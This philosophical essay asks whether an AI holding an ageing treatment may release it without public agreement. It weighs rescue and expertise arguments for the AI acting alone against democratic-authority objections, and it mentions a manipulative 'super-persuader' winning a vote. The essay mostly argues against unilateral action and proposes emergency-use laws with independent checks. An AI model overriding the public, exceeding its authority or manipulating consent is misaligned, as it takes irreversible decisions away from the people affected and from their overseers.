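Arneson (2019), in *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes*, treats a system of government as a tool that people should choose by comparing its results with those of the alternatives. He imagines five strangers roped together high on a mountain, three of them experienced climbers and two of them novices. The novices ask for an equal vote on the route because a wrong turn would affect them just as much. Arneson sides with the experienced climbers, even if they have to force the novices to go along. In his view, nobody has a right to take part in a decision if their participation makes it worse and causes others serious, avoidable harm.

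In his other example, a boatload of refugees sinks near a beach, where a few sunbathers with lifeguard training could organise the rest into a team that saves everyone. He argues that everybody has a duty to help and that ineffective efforts don't count, so everybody has a duty to obey the lifeguards. An AI with a life-saving treatment could see itself as the lifeguard and the public debate as a delay to the rescue.

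But Arneson denies that experts have a right to rule. Experts might make better laws and still leave people worse off, because having a vote can make people more public-spirited and more willing to cooperate. He would want the AI to count everything that follows from a release, including lost trust, which can lead fewer people to take a treatment. He also judges systems by how they work over time, so the break-even calculation for a single release is too narrow for him. He would have to ask whether, over all the decisions such AIs would face, people do better with AIs that act on their forecasts or with AIs that wait.

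The public also has knowledge about the ageing treatment that the novices lacked about the mountain. Whether a longer life is worth the upheaval in jobs and pensions depends partly on what people value, unlike the safest way down the mountain. Arneson accepts that people who know less overall may still know something that a good decision needs. He also thinks nobody has any idea how to build a neutral test of who understands justice best. An AI could know more biology than all of us and still be a poor judge of what justice requires.

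### A right to an equal say

In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, Christiano (2011) argues that because people disagree about justice and the common good, a society must treat its members as equals in a way they can all see. He calls this public equality. Democracy achieves it even when people can't agree on the right policy, because the losers can see that they had as much say as the winners.

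Arneson suggested that an autocracy could also treat people as equals if it produced just results. Christiano (2015), in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State*, replies that everyone's judgement is biased by their limited experience, so people whom the rulers exclude have good reason to think that their interests counted for less. A 45-year-old who fears that her boss will never retire couldn't check a claim by the AI that it has no interests of its own and weighed everybody equally, and she knows that the company that trained it does have interests.

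A better AI might remove some of these worries. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, consider a superintelligence that could infer people's preferences well enough to take account of them without asking. They leave open whether taking part in politics would still be valuable for its own sake or would come to seem "quaint and perverse". Christiano's argument would still hold unless people could also see for themselves that the AI had treated them as equals.

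He has also put the point more bluntly, in a passage that the philosopher Jason Brennan quotes critically in a book excerpt on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2016). The passage describes disregarding a democratic law as "treating myself like a god or the others like children". That seems a fair description of an AI that ignores a request to wait, though treating us like children is less insulting if its judgement really is that much better than ours.

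Christiano's view partly supports the costs of delay objection. He thinks equal votes are especially suitable where people have roughly equal stakes, and an 85-year-old has far more to lose from a two-year wait than a 20-year-old. But he means stakes in how a whole society develops, so unequal stakes in one issue don't undermine the case for voting. They are still a good reason to give the old and the ill more of a hearing than usual.

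He also thinks a democratic decision loses its authority if it clearly violates core democratic or liberal rights, even by barring one innocent citizen from an election or two. A rule that shut dying patients out of the debate might violate those rights, but a slow debate that includes them would not. The remedy he discusses is a court that can overturn the decision, which is very different from letting one side of the dispute enforce its own view.

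### Being right and being in charge

Estlund (2009) grants in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better which ones. He denies that this entitles them to rule. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks. Even a doctor's right to treat a patient comes mainly from the patient's consent, not the doctor's expertise.

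His model is a jury trial. If a jury acquits a man, his neighbours mustn't punish him, even if they know he is guilty. The verdict binds them because a trial examines the evidence carefully and does better than chance. A coin toss would be just as fair, but nobody would accept it as a way to convict people. The procedure must be the most accurate one that is acceptable from every reasonable point of view, even if a more accurate one is available.

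On this account, an AI that forecasts better than any vote is like a vigilante who is well informed but has no authority to act. Estlund says that even if the pope knew God's will directly, this would not justify coercing atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. A reasonable sceptic may find the AI's accuracy as hard to recognise as the pope's knowledge.

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks this is too lenient towards majorities. In *The Bossy Majority* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he argues that experts who stop a majority from imposing a tariff are mainly stopping it from bossing consumers. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he adds that "because I know best", if true, is a much more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". His tariff example fits the ageing treatment well because, if the AI offers it only to people who want it, the majority is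 arguably doing the bossing by keeping a medicine from a dying woman.

Estlund replied, in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), that majorities and experts both boss people and that some bosses can be legitimate. Elsewhere he describes democracy as a particular pattern of subjection to other people. His complaint is therefore that knowing best isn't enough to justify the AI's power, since he can't object merely to its exercising power. Caplan would have the much stronger argument if the treatment affected only the people who took it. But the ageing treatment would also change the pensions and careers of people who refused it, so the AI would be deciding for them too.

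Estlund also thinks that if refusing an authority would be wrong, refusing doesn't free anyone from it. He calls this normative consent, and he applies it only to the duty to obey, excluding coercion and other invasive acts. An AI would therefore go beyond his use of the idea if it argued that it may proceed as if the public had agreed because they would be wrong to refuse such a valuable treatment. Normative consent also wouldn't support acting on a predicted verdict, which concerns what people would accept, not what they ought to accept.

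### Rescue without consent

Wellman's theory is probably the most useful to someone who wants the AI to act. In *Samaritanism and the Duty to Obey the Law*, Wellman argues that governments can justify coercing people who never agreed to it because states provide crucial benefits, mainly protection from chaos and violence. He says that these benefits would be unavailable without states, and that states can provide them without imposing unreasonable burdens on the people they coerce. *Samaritanism and Political Obligation* traces the argument to the familiar idea that we must help others in peril or dire need.

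He illustrates this with a case in which Amy has a seizure and Beth takes Cathy's car without permission to drive Amy to hospital. Beth may do this if there is no other way to get Amy there in time and Cathy loses only the use of her car for a while. If there were a taxi, Beth should take that instead. If the only way to save Amy were to chop off Cathy's arm, Beth would have to let Amy die.

It also matters who benefits. Wellman points out that an investment company can't take over his savings without permission just because it would manage them well. For the same reason, the AI can't justify overriding people who object to the treatment by saying that they too will live longer. It has to appeal to the danger that other people are in.

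Is dying of old age during a debate that kind of danger? A woman who will die next year of heart failure is in as much trouble as one who is drowning, and it's no comfort to her that the cause is natural or that the same thing happens to everyone. But a treatment that only slows ageing wouldn't rescue her as a lifeguard would. Suppose it slows ageing by a fifth, and that people die when their bodies reach a certain biological age:

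- Someone with one year left would live for 15 months instead.
- Someone with 40 years left would live for 50. If she had to wait two years for the treatment, she would live for 49½.

The first person loses three months to the delay and the second loses six. Over 100 million people like the second, that is an enormous loss of 50 million life-years. But Beth's excuse for taking the car is that somebody's life is at stake, and it would be much weaker if she instead had a bus full of passengers who would each gain a few months. If the treatment reversed ageing, so that people close to death recovered, the comparison with drowning would be much closer.

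The AI would also have trouble meeting Wellman's other conditions. If a faster debate or provisional use would recover most of the loss, the AI would have an alternative to acting without agreement, just as someone who can take a taxi has an alternative to taking Cathy's car. The AI's action would also be harder to undo. Cathy gets her car back the same day, but nobody could easily restore the pension system and career ladder a society had before.

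Perhaps the AI could say that the public hasn't refused. *Defensive Harm, Consent, and Intervention* examines a rule of this kind for defending people from attack. It says the rule would allow someone to defend people who are asleep or unconscious, because they haven't validly refused, and compares this with emergency medicine. But unlike an unconscious patient, the public in the middle of a debate can answer, and it has asked for time to think. A predicted verdict also relies on hypothetical consent. The philosopher Enoch calls it perplexing that such consent could make any moral difference, although it seems hard to do without.

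### The people who die while others decide

These arguments wrongly make waiting sound neutral. Nobody asks the people who would die during the delay whether they agree to it, and the same is true of a pause on superintelligence.

Christiano's example of stem-cell research supports their complaint. Some people believe that destroying embryos for the research is murder, and others believe that banning it leaves sick people to suffer. He argues that people who have to tolerate what they regard as murder are "no less oppressed" than those who have to stand by and watch people suffer. He uses the example to defend each side's right to argue from its own convictions. He doesn't suggest that either side may go ahead on its own, but on his view the supporters of the ageing treatment would have a serious grievance if they lost.

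People who die during the debate cannot vote at the end of it. About 1.5% of the population would die in two years, which is 15,000 people in a country of a million voters. If four-fifths of them favoured the treatment, its supporters would lose 12,000 votes and its opponents 3,000, so the margin would shift against the treatment by about 0.9 percentage points. This would change the result only if the vote were close. Losing their voices in the debate could matter more, since dying patients led the campaign that changed the rules for AIDS drugs.

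A government could fix part of this without giving the AI any power. It could hear from the oldest and sickest people first and let them vote at the start, with their votes still counting if they died.

### Causing deaths and allowing them

Many people think it is worse to cause a death than to allow one. The philosopher Philippa Foot imagined a driver hurrying to save five people from drowning. She thought he may drive past someone else who needs help but may not run over a man trapped on the road, although one person dies either way. If she is right, an AI that releases a flawed treatment does something worse than an AI that waits while people die of old age. Arneson leaves room for this view, because he says moral limits on the means people use are compatible with choosing political arrangements by their results.

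The distinction can't justify unlimited delay, since few of its defenders think it outweighs an unlimited number of deaths. It also counts less against provisional use, because a volunteer who understands the risk has agreed to take it, unlike the man on the road.

The distinction between causing and allowing harm is a better defense for an AI that waits than for a government that forbids a company to sell a treatment. The government is stopping someone else from rescuing people, not just failing to rescue them itself. If a man on Arneson's beach held the lifeguard back for ten minutes while he thought things over, we would blame him for the drownings. So although the distinction gives the AI a reason to wait, it also gives the public a reason to decide quickly.

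### Everyone who feels sure can plead urgency

The day after a fire in the German parliament in February 1933, Hitler's government obtained an emergency decree that suspended freedom of speech and assembly until the regime fell. Arneson, who is open to nondemocratic government in principle, admits that the Soviet attempt to rule by one party's idea of justice had a "horrible" record. If urgency and certainty were enough to justify acting without public agreement, regimes like these could use them as easily as an honest rescuer.

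Honest mistakes would cause trouble too. Suppose ten AIs each consider releasing a treatment that would do more harm than good. Each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead, and their mistakes are independent of one another. The chance that at least one of them releases it is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

If one AI mistakenly goes ahead with the release, the nine that judged correctly can't undo it. AIs trained in similar ways would tend to make the same mistakes. This would lower the chance that any of them acts, but it would also make their agreement weaker evidence that they are right.

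Wellman bases his case for having a state on a similar worry. He argues that even well-meaning people would end up in violent conflict if each enforced their own idea of justice, partly because people are biased when they judge their own cases. Two AIs with opposite forecasts could likewise each claim to be justified in acting, one to release the treatment and the other to stop it.

Defenders of the AI can fairly reply that mistaken claims of urgency don't justify a ban on acting from urgency, because people would die under such a ban whenever the urgency was real. That is a good argument for a quick way to check these claims, but someone other than the AI should do the checking.

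### Speeding up the procedure or going round it

When drug reviews took too long, Congress gave the FDA deadlines and money for more reviewers, but it didn't let companies sell unreviewed drugs. The same choice arises for AI. Bostrom and his co-authors want governments to be able either to make decisions very quickly or to slow AI development until their ordinary procedures can keep up. They also warn against rushed, ill-conceived rules.

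A reform that recovers most of the loss from delay leaves the AI little to gain by acting alone. If the reform shortens public debate from two years to six months, acting without public agreement would save only six months. That smaller gain has to outweigh the risk of a mistake and the wrong of deciding for everyone.

Legislatures can move quickly when they want to. In March 2020, the British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act, a long and complicated law, in less than a week. But speed is dangerous if an AI is helping with the debate. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader" that could talk almost anyone into almost anything, and point out that consent would then mean much less than it does now. An AI that used such persuasion to win a vote in six weeks would still have acted without real public agreement.

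Reform may also fail. Opponents who expect to lose a vote have a reason to prevent one, and a government might let them. The AI would then have a stronger complaint, but it could still publish its estimate of the deaths, answer questions and press for a voting date. Christiano notes that people often see a protester's willingness to accept punishment as a sign of good faith. An AI that released the treatment openly and let people shut it down afterwards would behave better than one that acted in secret, but shutting it down wouldn't recall the treatment.

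### Emergency powers

Governments already have ways to act before the usual procedure is complete. The Roman republic appointed dictators to deal with crises, normally for six months at most. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations immediately. These lapse within about a week unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days even if it does.

Americans got their first Covid vaccines through such a power, emergency use authorisation, which Congress had created in 2004, years before the disease existed. The health secretary first had to declare that the circumstances justified using it. The FDA then had to find that a vaccine might work, that its known and potential benefits outweighed its known and potential risks, and that there was no adequate approved alternative. People could refuse the vaccine, and the FDA could revoke the authorisation.

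This answers "what makes you boss?" much better than being right does. Elected legislators had agreed to the procedure before they knew which company would benefit, and the company didn't decide whether there was an emergency. An official who takes charge without such a law is on weaker ground. In *Occam's Razor and Non-Voluntarist Accounts of Political Authority*, Maring (2017) considers a leader who seizes control in a disaster and gives sensible orders. People ought to follow them, but Maring argues against all the theories that this makes her a rightful authority without anyone's agreement.

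Time limits work badly when the person who holds the power can extend them. An American national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and the one that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 40 years later. Officials may also pick whichever law has the weakest checks. British ministers imposed the first Covid lockdown under an older public health law, which gave them about four weeks, instead of one, to get Parliament's approval.

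Ageing creates a further problem because it never stops. If natural deaths were enough for an emergency, the emergency would be permanent, and so would the AI's powers. Arneson might not object to this. In response to critics who say that expert rule is tolerable only for a short time, he imagines a mountain so tall that the climbers never get off it, and finds the case for letting the experts decide just as good. Anyone who disagrees with him needs to define the emergency by something temporary, such as the period between a treatment being ready and the public deciding about it.

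A law for that gap might work like this (the numbers are only examples):

1. The legislature sets the conditions before any such treatment exists.
2. An independent agency, not the AI, decides whether a treatment meets them.
3. Up to 50,000 volunteers can then take it, with most places going to people who can't afford to wait.
4. The permission ends after six months unless the legislature renews it, so a two-year debate would need three renewals.
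5. If the legislature doesn't renew it, no new patients start, but those already taking the treatment may continue.

The last rule avoids taking a life-extending drug away from people who depend on it. Extending 50,000 lives would hardly affect a large country's pensions. But with that limit, millions of people would still be waiting, so the law would reduce the pressure to hurry the debate without eliminating it.

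### What each philosopher could accept

None of the four rules out every early release, but they would attach different conditions to it:

| | Temporary release under a law passed beforehand | The AI acting on its own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Arneson** | Yes, if it gives better results than the alternatives | Only if letting AIs do this works out better over time, counting their mistakes and the loss of trust |
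| **Christiano** | Yes, if everyone had an equal say in the law and it respects basic rights | No, if people merely disagree. If the procedure violates core rights, a court could step in |
| **Estlund** | Yes, if every reasonable point of view could accept the procedure and it does better than chance | Not on the strength of its accuracy alone |
| **Wellman** | Yes, if people who refuse the treatment don't bear an unreasonable burden | Only to save others from serious peril, when nothing milder would work and the burden on everyone else is reasonable |

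All four could probably let an AI act without asking in some cases. If gas leaks into an apartment block at night, the AI that runs the building should open the vents while the residents are asleep. They would be dead before anyone could consult them, the harm to them from opening the vents is a cold bedroom, and they can close the vents in the morning. The ageing treatment is different because the AI can ask people first, the release would be very hard to reverse, and people who never wanted it would have to live with the effects.
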